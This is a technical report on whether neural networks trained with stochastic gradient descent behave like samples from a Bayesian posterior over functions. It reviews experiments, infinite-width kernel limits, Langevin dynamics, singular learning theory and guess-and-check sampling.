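Changing the architecture shifted both distributions in the same direction. On the clothing images, with cross-entropy and Adam, a plain convolutional network had a mean error of 2.25%. Adding max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch of the image, lowered the mean error to 1.96%. The function with the fewest errors became more probable under both Adam and the posterior, as expected if pooling helps by changing the prior.

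The neural tangent kernel matched SGD less well than the posterior did. Its functions covered only about two-thirds of the SGD runs and 77.5% of the posterior samples. It put a large share of its probability on one function with two errors, which left little for the others. Mingard and colleagues suspected that the kernel's infinitely small learning rate was the cause, but they had not established this.

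The match improved with more training data. With Adam and cross-entropy on the digits, the mean error was 6.65% for 1,000 training images, 3.33% for 5,000, 2.20% for 10,000 and 0.89% for 20,000. Over the same range, the probabilities under the two methods became more tightly correlated, and fewer functions made up 90% of the total probability. Agreement was poor with only 1,000 images. With squared loss, the functions found by sampling the posterior then accounted for only about 40% of the probability under Adagrad, another variant of SGD.

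### Changing the optimiser and its settings

In their published abstract, Mingard and colleagues call the posterior the "first order determinant" of where SGD ends up, but allow for "second order differences". Their experiments on training settings show how big these differences are. The table gives mean test errors for the same network trained on the same digits with cross-entropy. In the last column, training continued until the network had spent 64 epochs at zero training error.

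| Optimiser | Batch size | Mean error at first epoch with zero training error | Mean error after longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 32 | 1.13% | |
| Adam | 128 | 2.20% | 1.73% |
| Adam | 512 | 2.67% | |
| Adam, learning rate four times higher | 512 | 2.14% | |
| Adagrad | 128 | 2.63% | 2.19% |
| Adadelta | 128 | 1.23% | 1.17% |
| RMSprop | 128 | 1.02% | 1.01% |

The posterior doesn't depend on the optimiser, so it is the same in every row, and the spread from 1.01% to 2.67% must come from the training procedure. That spread is tiny next to the 50% error of guessing, but some settings had more than twice the error rate of others. Mingard and colleagues caution that the ranking may not hold for other test sets or better-tuned optimisers. A difference of less than two errors per hundred images could also come from a few difficult digits.

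The probabilities of individual functions give more detail than the averages. Adam with batches of 32 reached nearly the same distribution as RMSprop, another variant of SGD, with batches of 128. When Adam used batches of 512, quadrupling the learning rate brought the probabilities of its most probable functions back in line with those for batches of 128, but made the match worse for rarer functions. The mean error recovered because it depends mostly on the probable functions. Longer training reduced the scatter around the posterior's predictions.

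With squared loss, the trend reversed and larger batches gave lower errors, because training then arrived even more often at a few functions that were already the most probable. An explanation based on batch noise therefore has to include the loss function.

### Training on partly random labels

The agreement broke down when Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels, using 10,000 digits, squared loss and 50 test images. SGD still found functions that held 99.3% of the posterior's probability, but only 24.3% of its runs ended on them. The rest reached functions that did not appear in the posterior sample. The mean error was 5.8% for the posterior and 13.4% for SGD.

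Small samples can't explain this result. If both samples had come from the same broad distribution, many functions would have appeared in only one of them, but the share of functions missing from the other sample would have been similar for both. Mean error is also easy to estimate even when no function appears twice. On these data, networks drawn from the posterior would have made fewer than half as many mistakes as trained ones, so the optimiser substantially increased the error.

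Mingard and colleagues attribute the breakdown to a weaker bias in the posterior. Their estimates partly support this. As they corrupted more labels, the probability of a function fell less steeply with its number of errors, and the many functions with more errors gained weight. They expect training to follow the posterior only when differences in probability are large enough to outweigh everything else that affects training. But random labels also force the network to memorise exceptions, which takes longer, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from the weaker bias.

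### How strong the evidence is

The agreement on clean digits is less surprising than it seems given 10^30 possible functions. Mingard and colleagues left functions that appeared fewer than ten times off the main part of their plots, so with a million samples that part shows only probabilities from about one in 100,000 up to one. Agreement within a factor of ten is good over that range, but the optimiser could still have a bias of its own. Also, only 166,751 labellings of 100 images have at most three errors, so two classifiers that accurate can disagree in far fewer than 10^30 ways.

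Functions that were likely under SGD but unlikely under the posterior would have appeared in the SGD sample, and these made up only 2.3% of the runs. Mingard and colleagues make a similar point about the greater scatter in their cross-entropy results. In the plain-language post, they argue that optimisers don't reach functions with a low posterior, and that SGD would need a very strong bias to overcome differences of 200 orders of magnitude. This is a good answer to the claim that SGD is the main reason the networks generalise. It gives little evidence about whether SGD favours some of the few hundred most probable functions over others, and they accept that they can only conjecture that SGD follows the same trend for the remaining functions.

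A more serious objection comes from their own appendix. For each test image i, they measured the probability p_i of a wrong label. These error rates varied by many orders of magnitude, and for both methods the errors on different images were nearly independent. The probability of a function was therefore close to a simple product:

P(f|S) ≈ product of p_i over the images f gets wrong × product of (1 − p_i) over the images it gets right

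Suppose that a test set has 100 images, and that a method mislabels six of them independently 30% of the time each and never mislabels the other 94. Its mean error is 1.8%. It can produce 64 functions, 39 of which account for 90% of the probability. Suppose that a second method mislabels the same six images independently 25% of the time each. It can produce the same 64 functions, and each function's probability differs between the methods by less than a factor of three. This resembles the result on MNIST, but the agreement arises only because the two methods have similar error rates on each image.

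So the hundreds of points in such a comparison may provide only about as much independent evidence as the handful of hard images. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that the similar error rates help explain the correlation between the two distributions. A shared prior could make the rates match, but so could badly written digits, which two quite different classifiers might both get wrong. The neural tangent kernel is a partial check, since it matched SGD less well despite a similar mean error. Comparing SGD with an equally accurate classifier of an unrelated kind would be a better check.

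Independence also limits what one can infer about larger test sets. Doubling the number of test images roughly squares the number of samples needed, so Mingard and colleagues propose estimating the probabilities for a large set by multiplying those for smaller ones. But multiplying compounds any small differences in the error rates. The agreement within a factor of ten was found on sets of around 100 images, and there is no reason to expect the same factor for 10,000.

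The tasks were also favourable. All had two classes, although MNIST and Fashion-MNIST come with ten, and the errors on clean data were low. This was partly for practical reasons. For the film reviews, the researchers removed the most common words so that some functions would recur often enough to be counted. Functions recur when the posterior is concentrated on a few of them, and Mingard and colleagues also found the best agreement under that condition. They say the optimiser may matter more on tasks with larger errors, and the post lists tanh networks in the chaotic regime as another case they had not tested extensively.

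### Errors in the estimated posterior

Both estimates of the posterior only approximate the distribution that guess and check would give. The squared-loss formula requires outputs close to 1 or −1 on the training images, while guess and check would accept any output with the right sign. Mingard and colleagues concede that this treats training and test labels differently, though they believe the effect is small. Expectation propagation uses the right condition but tends to underestimate probabilities, so Mingard and colleagues multiplied all the estimates for a task by a constant to make them sum to one. The constant was 3.59 for the digits, 97 for the radar signals and 115,000 for the film reviews. This correction can't create a correlation, because it scales every function's probability by the same factor. But it means the cross-entropy results for the reviews are evidence only about relative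 probabilities. For absolute values, the researchers relied on the smaller squared-loss experiment.

They could test both approximations against actual guess and check on the Boolean network with seven inputs. They drew ten billion settings of its weights, kept those that gave the right output on 32 training inputs, and counted how often each function on all 128 inputs appeared. They did this for seven target functions, chosen from those that random networks produce fairly often, since otherwise too few draws would have fitted. For every target, SGD's probabilities correlated with those of the exact posterior and were of similar size. With cross-entropy, SGD reached the most likely function about twice as often as under the posterior. Squared-loss sampling also agreed reasonably well with guess and check. Expectation propagation was accurate for the simplest targets but gave values far too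 low for complex ones, and for the most complex it never produced the same function twice.

This is a cleaner test than the one on images because it does not assume infinite width. The factor of two is small on a logarithmic scale, but as Mingard and colleagues point out, it can change the average error noticeably when one function has much of the probability. However, the network was tiny, and all the target functions had high probability under its prior.

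For the image networks, the posterior is still that of an infinitely wide network, while SGD trains a finite one. Mingard and colleagues used wide layers to keep the two close, but a difference between the posterior and the trained networks could come from the finite width as well as from SGD. Only approximate methods can sample a finite network's posterior, and the paper cites an earlier study that used one and found larger differences from SGD.

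### Finite networks and their infinite-width limits

Researchers compared trained networks with Gaussian processes by accuracy before anyone compared them function by function. Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes*, extended the Gaussian process limit to convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. They proved that, without pooling, sharing filters across positions gives the same posterior as using separate filters at each position, in the limit of infinitely many filters. But in finite networks trained with SGD and suitable settings, sharing filters improved accuracy substantially.

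On CIFAR-10, Novak and colleagues report a test error of 14.85% for a trained convolutional network with pooling and 22.57% for the corresponding Gaussian process, though they could compute only one Gaussian process of this kind because the computation was so demanding. Guessing would give an error of 90%, so the infinite-width prior accounts for about 67 of the 75 points between guessing and the trained network. *Predicting the outputs of finite deep neural networks trained with noisy gradients* (2020) reports a gap of about 17 points in one of Novak and colleagues' comparisons without pooling.

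These gaps depended on how the researchers trained the networks. When they used a small learning rate and trained to zero training error, convolutional networks without pooling did worse than the Gaussian process. The trained networks did better than the Gaussian process when they used ReLUs with a large learning rate, or when training stopped before they had fitted all the training data. Fully connected networks showed no comparable advantage over their Gaussian processes. Novak and colleagues did not test Bayesian networks of finite width, so they could not tell how much of the advantage came from SGD and how much from the finite number of filters.

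In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) changed one training choice at a time on CIFAR-10, starting from squared loss with a small constant learning rate and no weight decay. With these starting settings, the infinite versions of fully connected networks and of convolutional networks without pooling were more accurate than the finite ones. With pooling, the finite network was more accurate. A larger learning rate raised accuracy by about one or two percentage points in most cases and by five in one. Weight decay added one or two points in every case. For the convolutional network without pooling, weight decay together with early stopping added 10 to 15 points and made it more accurate than the Gaussian process. Early stopping leaves some training errors, so that last comparison falls outside the zero-error setting in which this report defines the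 posterior over functions.

Comparisons of this kind also favour the Gaussian process, because its prediction is the posterior mean, which averages over all the functions that fit, while a trained network is a single function. The function-by-function test doesn't have this bias. If SGD sampled from the posterior, one trained network should do worse than the posterior mean, and the average of many trained networks should match it. Lee and colleagues found both results for fully connected networks. For convolutional networks with pooling, however, averages of trained networks were clearly better than the best Gaussian process, so sampling from the infinite-width posterior can't fully explain what those networks learn.

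The choice of architecture made a larger difference than any of this. After the same image preprocessing, the Gaussian process reached 59.7% accuracy with the fully connected architecture, 69.4% with convolution and 83.5% with convolution and pooling. Changing the prior alone raised accuracy by almost 24 points. The same preprocessing brought the Gaussian process with pooling to within one or two points of the finite network in its basic form.

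Part of the advantage of finite networks may not come from SGD. *Predicting the outputs of finite deep neural networks trained with noisy gradients* added noise to the gradients during training and found that a finite convolutional network without pooling could still outperform its Gaussian process. The paper predicts that accuracy under this procedure peaks at some finite width, then declines towards that of the Gaussian process as the network widens. An infinite-width posterior can therefore understate what a finite network's prior contributes, and some of the gaps on CIFAR-10 may be errors in the approximation.

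*Almost Bayesian* (2025) compared finite networks with an approximation of their own posterior. The researchers trained many identical fully connected networks on an artificial dataset of points in two crescents. They estimated the posterior with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to the steps of SGD so that, over a long run, the weights approximate samples from the posterior. They then sorted the solutions into clusters. SGD gave one cluster more probability than the posterior did. The two agreed almost completely after the researchers tempered the SGD distribution, which usually means raising its probabilities to a power and rescaling them. But they fitted the strength of the tempering to the observed results, so the experiment supports a looser relation than equality.

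Even close agreement over functions would not imply agreement over weights. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) derives the long-run distribution of SGD for a simple, exactly solvable model. All its probability lies on a one-dimensional set of weights, while the Bayesian posterior spreads over the whole space. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, is therefore infinite.

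## Why training might reproduce the prior's preferences

Gradient descent follows the local slope of the loss, and its update rule contains no measure of how much of weight space computes a given function. The close match between training and posterior sampling on clean digits therefore needs an explanation. One can prove that the two match exactly in a linear model. The arguments for neural networks are less rigorous and rest on assumptions that real training violates to varying degrees.

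### The linear model, where the match is exact

A linear model multiplies each component of its input x by a weight and adds up the results, so its prediction is w·x. For one example with target y, the squared loss is ½(w·x − y)² and its gradient is (w·x − y)x. Every step of gradient descent on this example therefore moves the weights along the direction of x.

Suppose the only training example is x = (1, 2) with y = 2. The weights that fit it lie on the line w1 + 2w2 = 2. Starting at (0, 0), gradient descent moves in the direction (1, 2) until it reaches the line at (0.4, 0.8). Starting at (1, 0) with a learning rate of 0.1, it moves to (1.1, 0.2), then to (1.15, 0.3), halving the error each time, and ends at (1.2, 0.4). In both cases it ends at the point on the line closest to where it started.

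Suppose the start is drawn from a standard Gaussian, so the two weights are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Any start is the sum of a part along (1, 2) and a part along the perpendicular direction (2, −1). Training always changes the first part to (0.4, 0.8) and leaves the second unchanged. Over many starts, the end points therefore form a Gaussian along the line, centred on (0.4, 0.8) with variance 1.

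Bayesian conditioning gives the same distribution. Requiring w1 + 2w2 = 2 fixes the part of the weight vector along (1, 2) at (0.4, 0.8). Under a standard Gaussian prior, the perpendicular part is independent of the part along (1, 2), so it keeps its mean of 0 and variance of 1. A trained model is therefore an exact sample from the posterior over weights, and so also over functions.

The argument is the same for n examples that the model can fit exactly. Let P be the projection onto the space spanned by the training inputs, I the identity matrix, and w* the shortest weight vector that fits. Gradient descent from w_0 ends at

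w_end = w* + (I − P) w_0

and conditioning a standard Gaussian on the n labels gives the distribution of the right-hand side. Small batches make no difference if the learning rate is small enough, because each step is still a combination of training inputs. Matthews and colleagues set out this way of sampling a posterior in 2017 and called it "sample-then-optimise".

The match depends on the shape of the initialisation distribution. Suppose w1 starts with variance 4 and w2 with variance 1. The posterior mean then moves to (1, 0.5), because w1 varies more under the prior and so accounts for more of the label. But the average end point of gradient descent stays at (0.4, 0.8), because the steps still point along (1, 2). Restoring the match would require a learning rate for w1 four times as large as that for w2.

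Whether training reproduces the prior's preferences also depends on the loss. Mingard and colleagues cite a proof that on logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy, SGD finds the boundary with the largest margin, the one furthest from the nearest training points. Every initialisation therefore leads to the same classifier, while the posterior is spread over all the boundaries that separate the classes.

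### What carries over to wide networks

If we freeze every layer of a network except the last, the frozen layers turn each input into a fixed list of numbers, so the output is linear in the weights that training changes. The linear argument then applies, and as the layers become infinitely wide, the trained networks become samples from the posterior of the neural network Gaussian process.

Practical training changes all the layers. Lee, Xiao and colleagues showed in 2019, in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent*, that a wide enough network still behaves like a linear model, because each weight moves so little that a first-order approximation around the start remains accurate. But the relevant kernel is now the neural tangent kernel, Θ(x, x′), which is the dot product of the gradients of the network's outputs for x and x′ with respect to its weights.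 With squared loss, a network whose initial function is f_0 ends at

f_end(x) = f_0(x) + Θ_xS (Θ_SS)^(−1) (y − f_0(S))

where f_0(S) is the list of initial outputs on the training set. The correction takes the initial errors on the training inputs and spreads them to x according to the similarity that Θ assigns. One can draw a sample from the Gaussian process posterior with the same formula, using K, the covariance of the initial outputs, in place of Θ. In a plain linear model both kernels equal x·x′, which is why the match there is exact. In a deep network they generally differ.

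The difference between K and Θ can change a predicted label, as an invented example shows. Suppose one training image has target 1 and initial output 0.2, so it needs a correction of 0.8, and one test image has initial output −0.5. If half of the correction carries over to the test image under K, the posterior sample gives −0.5 + 0.4 = −0.1. If 80% carries over under Θ, the trained network gives −0.5 + 0.64 = 0.14, which is on the other side of the class boundary.

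When all layers of a very wide network are trained, the outputs over many random starts still follow a Gaussian distribution and still fit every training label, but this distribution is generally not the posterior. If the linear theory were the main reason for the measured agreement on the digits, SGD should have followed the neural tangent kernel at least as closely as it followed the posterior. It followed the posterior more closely, which suggests that another explanation is needed.

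### Basin volumes and basins of attraction

A less precise argument uses only the sizes of regions in weight space. The basin volume of a function f is its prior probability P(f). The size of its basin of attraction is the prior probability of the starting weights from which training reaches f, and Mingard and colleagues describe the optimiser distribution as a measure of this size. Among functions that fit the training data, basin volumes can differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude. Training would then need an extraordinary bias for the basins of attraction to rank in a different order from the basin volumes.

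To see what this assumes, we can write P_SGD(f|S) = E(f) P(f), where E(f) is the factor by which the basin of attraction exceeds the basin volume. On average this factor is very large, because hardly any starting weights already fit the data, but training takes nearly all starting weights to a function that does. Since P_B(f|S) = P(f)/P(S), training matches the posterior exactly if E(f) is 1/P(S) for every function that fits the data, and roughly if E(f) varies much less than P(f).

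Suppose E(f) varies by a factor of up to a thousand. Training would still be at least 10^46 times less likely to find a function with a posterior probability of 10^−50 than one with a probability of 0.1. But it could easily find a function with a probability of 0.02 more often than the one with 0.1. The argument therefore predicts which functions training will find at all, but gives little information about how often it will find each of the most probable ones. It should also fail when the posterior only weakly favours some functions over others, as may have happened when Mingard and colleagues corrupted the labels.

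The weak premise is that E(f) varies so little. Suppose a network has a single weight between 0 and 1 and two regions of zero loss, A from 0.20 to 0.21 and B from 0.80 to 0.90. The loss peaks at 0.70 and slopes down towards A on one side and B on the other. From a uniformly random start, gradient descent reaches A in 70% of runs, although A makes up only 9% of the posterior. It would do so even if A were only 10^−50 wide. A huge difference in volume is therefore not enough without the further assumption that the ridges of a real loss surface do not separate the starting points in this way. That assumption does not follow from the definition of gradient descent.

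Volume ratios in high dimensions can also exaggerate how much training would have to favour one function over another. In a space of d dimensions, volume grows as the dth power of length. If two regions of the same shape in a space of a million weights differ in volume by a factor of 10^200, their widths differ by only about 0.05%. Training would reverse the ranking if it extended the smaller region's basin, relative to the larger region's, by slightly more than this in every direction. A slight bias that was consistent across most directions would also be enough.

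Training can also start in an unrepresentative part of weight space, which is another reason for caution. When Peleg and Hein rescaled the starting weights, SGD's accuracy rose but no P(f) changed, so the rescaling must have changed the basins of attraction and not the basin volumes.

### Langevin dynamics

The ridge in the one-weight example would not matter if training included enough random motion to cross it repeatedly. Physicists describe this sort of motion with the Langevin equation:

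dθ/dt = −∇C(θ) + ξ(t)

Here C is the loss summed over the training examples plus a penalty on large weights, and ξ(t) is a random push that is independent from moment to moment and equally strong in every direction. A temperature, T, sets its variance. After enough time, the weights follow a Boltzmann distribution, with probability density proportional to e^(−C(θ)/T).

Two opposing flows balance at this distribution. The slope carries probability density p downhill at a rate of p∇C, and the noise spreads it from dense regions to sparse ones at a rate of T∇p. They cancel when T∇p = −p∇C, which gives p proportional to e^(−C/T). If the loss is cross-entropy and T = 1, e^(−C) is the likelihood multiplied by a Gaussian prior, so the long-run distribution is a posterior over weights.

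An appendix to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith and Le, 2017) shows that such a process ends in the bowl around a particular minimum with probability proportional to the integral of e^(−C) over that bowl. A wide bowl is therefore more probable than a narrow one of the same depth. A bowl with a hundred times less curvature than another in one direction is ten times as probable, and if the same is true in 50 independent directions, it is 10^50 times as probable.

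The prior in this posterior comes from the penalty on large weights, not from the initialisation, because the long-run distribution doesn't depend on where the process starts. In the example with x = (1, 2), noise without a penalty would carry the weights further and further along the line w1 + 2w2 = 2, where the loss is flat. Adding the penalty ½(w1² + w2²) keeps them near the origin and corresponds to a standard Gaussian prior. So even perfect Langevin dynamics would reproduce the initialisation's preferences only if the penalty corresponded to a prior that matched the initialisation.

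Smith and Le measure the strength of SGD's own noise by

g = η(n/b − 1)

where η is the learning rate, n the number of training examples and b the batch size. If the covariance of the gradients were constant and equal in every direction, SGD would follow a Langevin equation with a temperature proportional to g. But an engineer chooses η and b for speed and accuracy, and there is no reason for the resulting temperature to be 1. The actual noise is also stronger in some directions than in others, and changes as the weights move.

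### How far SGD's noise departs from the ideal

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, calculated the long-run distribution of the weights near a single minimum when SGD runs with a constant learning rate. They assumed that the noise is Gaussian, that its covariance is constant near the minimum, that the steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion, and that the loss is a bowl curving upwards in every direction. Under these assumptions, the weights settle into a Gaussian distribution around the minimum.

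For one weight, let a be the curvature of the average loss and c the variance of the gradient from one example to another. With n examples, batches of size b and learning rate η, SGD's long-run variance is ηc/(2ba), while the posterior variance is 1/(na). They are equal if η = 2b/(nc). With several weights, one learning rate usually can't make the two variances equal for every weight. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, batches of 10, and two weights whose gradient variances are 1 and 4. The formula that Mandt and colleagues derive for the best single learning rate gives 0.008. SGD's variance is then 40% of the posterior variance for the first weight and 160% for the second.

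"Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference" proves that SGD would sample exactly from the posterior if it multiplied each gradient by the inverse of the noise covariance and a suitable constant. This amounts to a separate learning rate for every direction, with smaller steps where the noise is stronger. Ordinary SGD doesn't do this. Adagrad adjusts each weight's step size, but according to the square root of a similar quantity, so it doesn't match the formula either.

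Overparameterised networks violate the assumption about the bowl, because the weights that fit the data form a continuous set and the loss is flat along it. They can also violate Mandt and colleagues' separate requirement that the noise acts in every direction. When a network fits every training target exactly under squared loss, the gradient is zero for each example and therefore for any batch. The noise disappears, and SGD stops instead of continuing to sample. Under cross-entropy the gradients never reach zero, but they shrink as the network assigns higher probability to the correct labels.

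In *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles for deep networks* (2018), Chaudhari and Soatto found that the covariance matrix of the gradients in deep networks can have a rank as low as 1% of its dimension, so nearly all the noise lies in a small share of the directions. They showed that with such unequal noise, the long-run distribution of the weights follows a different potential from the training loss, and the most likely paths resemble closed loops rather than random jitter around a minimum. Such loops don't occur in a Boltzmann distribution under the Langevin equation, because the flows of probability cancel everywhere.

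Even with ideal noise, SGD needs time to move between minima. Mandt and colleagues divide training into an initial search, an approach to a minimum, and a final phase in which SGD samples around that minimum. They note that the time to escape a minimum typically grows exponentially with the height of the barrier around it. Mingard and colleagues usually stopped training long before the weights could have moved back and forth between distant minima, so the Langevin argument can't explain the agreement they measured. It also can't explain why full-batch gradient descent, which has no noise, generalises nearly as well as SGD.

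### The arrival of the frequent

An idea from evolutionary theory does not require equilibrium. Usually many genotypes (genetic sequences) produce the same phenotype (the resulting trait). In *The arrival of the frequent* (2014), Schaper and Louis simulated populations evolving under two maps from genotype to phenotype, one random and one based on how RNA molecules fold. They found that the time before mutation first produced a phenotype was roughly inversely proportional to the share of genotypes that code for it. These shares can vary by many orders of magnitude, so a population may settle on a common phenotype before a fitter but rarer one appears.

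In the comparison with evolution, a network's weights correspond to the genotype and the function it computes to the phenotype. Suppose that training wanders through weight space, meets each function that fits the training set S at a rate proportional to its prior probability P(f), and stops at the first one it meets. The probability that it stops at f is then P(f) divided by the sum of P over all functions that fit S, which equals the Bayesian posterior P_B(f|S). This result doesn't require training to revisit functions or reach a steady state.

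This argument suits experiments that stop at zero training error, but it assumes that training encounters functions at rates proportional to their prior probabilities. Schaper and Louis found that random mutations come close to this in their models, though the RNA map had additional correlations. SGD instead takes short steps downhill from one starting point, so it encounters only the functions near its path, and the slope makes some of those more likely than others. The assumption would hold only if functions were about as common along typical training paths as in weight space as a whole.

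Mingard and colleagues found that training for longer after reaching zero error reduced the scatter around the posterior's predictions. This also suggests that the explanation involves more than which fitting solution training reaches first. If that were the whole explanation, the match would not improve after the first fit.

### Singular learning theory

The arguments about basins, noise and arrival all rely on some solutions occupying far more volume than others. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes how the volume near a perfect fit depends on the shape of the loss. Levine (2026) introduces the theory with small examples in *Math for AI safety*.

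Take two weights, a and b, each between −1 and 1. If the loss is a² + b², it is below a small number ε inside a disc of area πε. If the loss is a²b², it is zero along both axes and below ε inside a cross whose area is of order √ε log(1/ε). At ε = 0.0001, the disc covers 0.008% of the square and the cross covers 5.6%. At ε = 0.000001, the cross is about 10,000 times as large as the disc.

In general, for small ε, the prior volume of weights with a loss within ε of the minimum is approximately

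V(ε) = k ε^λ (log(1/ε))^(m−1)

where k is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient and the whole number m is its multiplicity. For a bowl in d dimensions that curves upwards in every direction, λ = d/2 and m = 1. The cross has λ = 1/2 and m = 2. A smaller λ means that good solutions are more plentiful.

Neural networks have small learning coefficients partly because some weights have no effect when others take particular values. For example, if all the connections leading out of a hidden unit are zero, the weights leading into it can take any value without changing the function. A function that needs few hidden units can therefore leave many weights free, which is one way a simple function can occupy a large volume.

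The learning coefficient enters the posterior through the free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the likelihood averaged over the prior. For the weights around a particular solution with average training loss L, the free energy is approximately

F = nL + λ log n

plus terms that grow more slowly with n. One can see where λ log n comes from by noting that n examples can only distinguish losses that differ by more than about 1/n. The volume of weights within 1/n of the best loss is roughly n^(−λ), and minus its logarithm is λ log n. The posterior probability of a neighbourhood is proportional to e^(−F), so it depends on both fit and volume.

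Suppose one solution has λ = 10 and another has λ = 12 but a loss that is lower by 0.001. With 10,000 examples, the posterior favours the simpler solution by a factor of about 4,500, leaving constants aside, because the difference in volume outweighs the difference in loss. With 100,000 examples, it favours the better-fitting solution by a factor of more than 10^33. If the losses are equal, the posterior always favours the solution with the smaller λ, given enough examples. *Patterning* (2026) calls this internal model selection. Watanabe also proved that the expected error of predictions averaged over the posterior is about λ/n, so the solutions that the posterior favours generalise best.

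These results assume that the loss is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point, and that the network can represent the true distribution exactly. They concern weights under a gradual likelihood and a growing dataset, whereas the function-by-function experiments used a fixed dataset and often an all-or-nothing likelihood. Levine stresses that the results are exact for Bayesian learning but not for SGD.

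### Whether SGD follows the learning coefficient

A popular conjecture is that training time plays a role similar to the number of examples. As the number of examples grows, the posterior can jump from a simple solution with a higher loss to a more complicated one with a lower loss. In SGD training, the loss sometimes falls in steps while the estimated learning coefficient rises in steps. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports the same pattern in an agent that learns to find cheese in a maze, with regret (the shortfall from the best possible reward) in place of the loss. But it describes the link between the theory and SGD as conjectural. Levine explains part of the difficulty in establishing this link using deep linear networks, where the plateaus between drops in the loss lie near saddle points, at which the loss still falls in some directions.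 The usual definition of the learning coefficient applies only at a minimum, so mathematicians first have to decide what to measure at a saddle.

In *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, Larsson (2026) studies how the weights move once the loss is already zero. He uses Langevin dynamics with equally strong noise in every direction and takes the limit where the loss confines the weights to perfect fits. One of his examples is a family of losses that includes a⁴b², which is zero on both axes. The learning coefficient is 1/2 on the a-axis, where b = 0, and 1/4 on the b-axis, where a = 0.

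Suppose the weights start on the a-axis. The noise keeps knocking them slightly off it, and the loss pushes them back. The valley around the axis widens as a approaches zero, so the weights have more room to move on the side nearer the origin. This produces an average drift of −2/a towards the origin, which is ten times as strong at a = 0.01 as at a = 0.1. When the weights reach the origin, they cross to the b-axis, where the solutions have the smaller learning coefficient. They stay on that axis, moving back and forth along it.

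Larsson derives a candidate for the limiting motion under any real-analytic loss. In this motion, the weights move towards solutions with smaller learning coefficients and don't return. He leaves open whether the process converges to this candidate. His method doesn't extend directly to the unequal noise of SGD, and the theory doesn't cover networks with ReLUs because their loss is not real-analytic. The candidate motion is a way that noise could favour larger volumes without the weights first exploring the whole of weight space, but the weights still have to reach the solutions with smaller learning coefficients by moving continuously through perfect fits.

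Hennick and De Baerdemacker try to describe SGD's own motion in *Almost Bayesian*. They model the later part of training as diffusion through a porous material, where dead ends and narrow passages slow a particle down. In their theory, the distance R that the weights have moved after time t grows as

R(t) ∝ t^(d_s/(2λ))

where the spectral dimension, d_s, describes how quickly the process reaches new weights. Ordinary random motion has an exponent of 1/2. For a small language model trained on children's stories they measured an exponent of 0.33, so a thousand times as many steps would take the weights about ten times as far, compared with 32 times for ordinary random motion. For ResNet18, an image-recognition network, the exponent was 0.004, and the same increase in steps would add less than 3% to the distance.

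If the process settles into a local steady state, its density is proportional to e^(−γL/D), where L is the loss, γ is a constant and D is an effective diffusion rate that depends on λ and d_s. This has the form of a Boltzmann distribution with D as the temperature. In a region where λ is roughly constant, raising SGD's density to a power proportional to D and multiplying by the prior recovers the posterior. Hennick and De Baerdemacker interpret the difference between SGD's density and the posterior as a result of SGD being unable to reach some regions to which the posterior gives weight.

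Power laws fit the measured distances closely, so the slow movement of the weights is well supported. The role of the learning coefficient, λ, is less certain. Hennick and De Baerdemacker calculated d_s from the measured exponent and an estimate of λ, so the fit could be good even if λ didn't affect the motion. They also tested their prediction that d_s is at most λ, but when d_s is calculated this way, the prediction is equivalent to the exponent being at most 1/2. The test confirms that the weights spread no faster than in ordinary random motion, which is compatible with other explanations. The theory also assumes large batches and an approximate steady state, and it doesn't explicitly cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which Mingard and colleagues used in several comparisons.

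## Drawing random weights until a network fits the data

When Mingard and colleagues compared SGD with the posterior on image data, they estimated the posterior for infinitely wide networks. Guess and check doesn't need this approximation, because the networks it keeps are exact samples from the posterior of the finite network. Researchers can then train the same architecture on the same examples with SGD and see whether the trained networks predict better than these samples. However, guess and check can take many draws to find a network that fits the data.

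### How the cost grows

Take the random networks that are right on the first i − 1 training examples, and let a_i be the fraction of them that are also right on example i. The fraction of all random networks that fit n examples is then

P(S) = a_1 × a_2 × … × a_n

and guess and check needs 1/P(S) draws on average for each network it keeps. If random networks labelled images by tossing coins, every factor would be 1/2. Sixteen images in two classes would then take about 65,000 draws per network, and 32 images would take 4.3 billion. With ten classes, every factor would be 1/10, and 16 images would take 10^16 draws.

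Random networks that fit a few examples tend to label new images better than chance, so fitting more images takes fewer draws than it would if each label were a coin toss. If these networks are right on 83% of new images, an additional training image rejects about 17% of them and raises the expected number of draws by about a fifth. The number of draws still grows exponentially unless accuracy keeps rising towards 100%. The first few images can take more draws than coin tosses would, since random networks can be biased towards giving every image the same label, as Peleg and Hein point out. In practice, guess and check works for two classes and a few dozen images.

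### The volume hypothesis

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, used guess and check to test whether good predictions require a gradient-based optimiser. They drew each of the more than 10,000 weights in a LeNet uniformly between −1 and 1. The network had to distinguish two classes from MNIST or CIFAR-10 after training on 2 to 32 images. Bad solutions existed, because the same network could fit all its training images and still misclassify 10,000 test images.

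Chiang and colleagues compared guess and check with SGD among networks with similar training loss, rather than by overall averages. Scaling up the weights of a ReLU network that already classifies its training images correctly can make its loss arbitrarily small, so the raw loss doesn't show how well the network fits. They therefore normalised the weights of each layer before calculating the loss, then sorted the networks into bins by the result. Within each bin, the two methods had very similar test accuracy. Guess and check also did much better than linear models. Both methods were more accurate in the bins with lower loss, although every network had a perfect training score.

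To explain this, they proposed the volume hypothesis, which is that the implicit bias of neural networks may come from differences in volume between basins of the loss, "with good hypothesis classes occupying larger volumes" (quoted in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, 2025). On this view, SGD finds good solutions mainly because there are more of them, and any bias of SGD itself is secondary.

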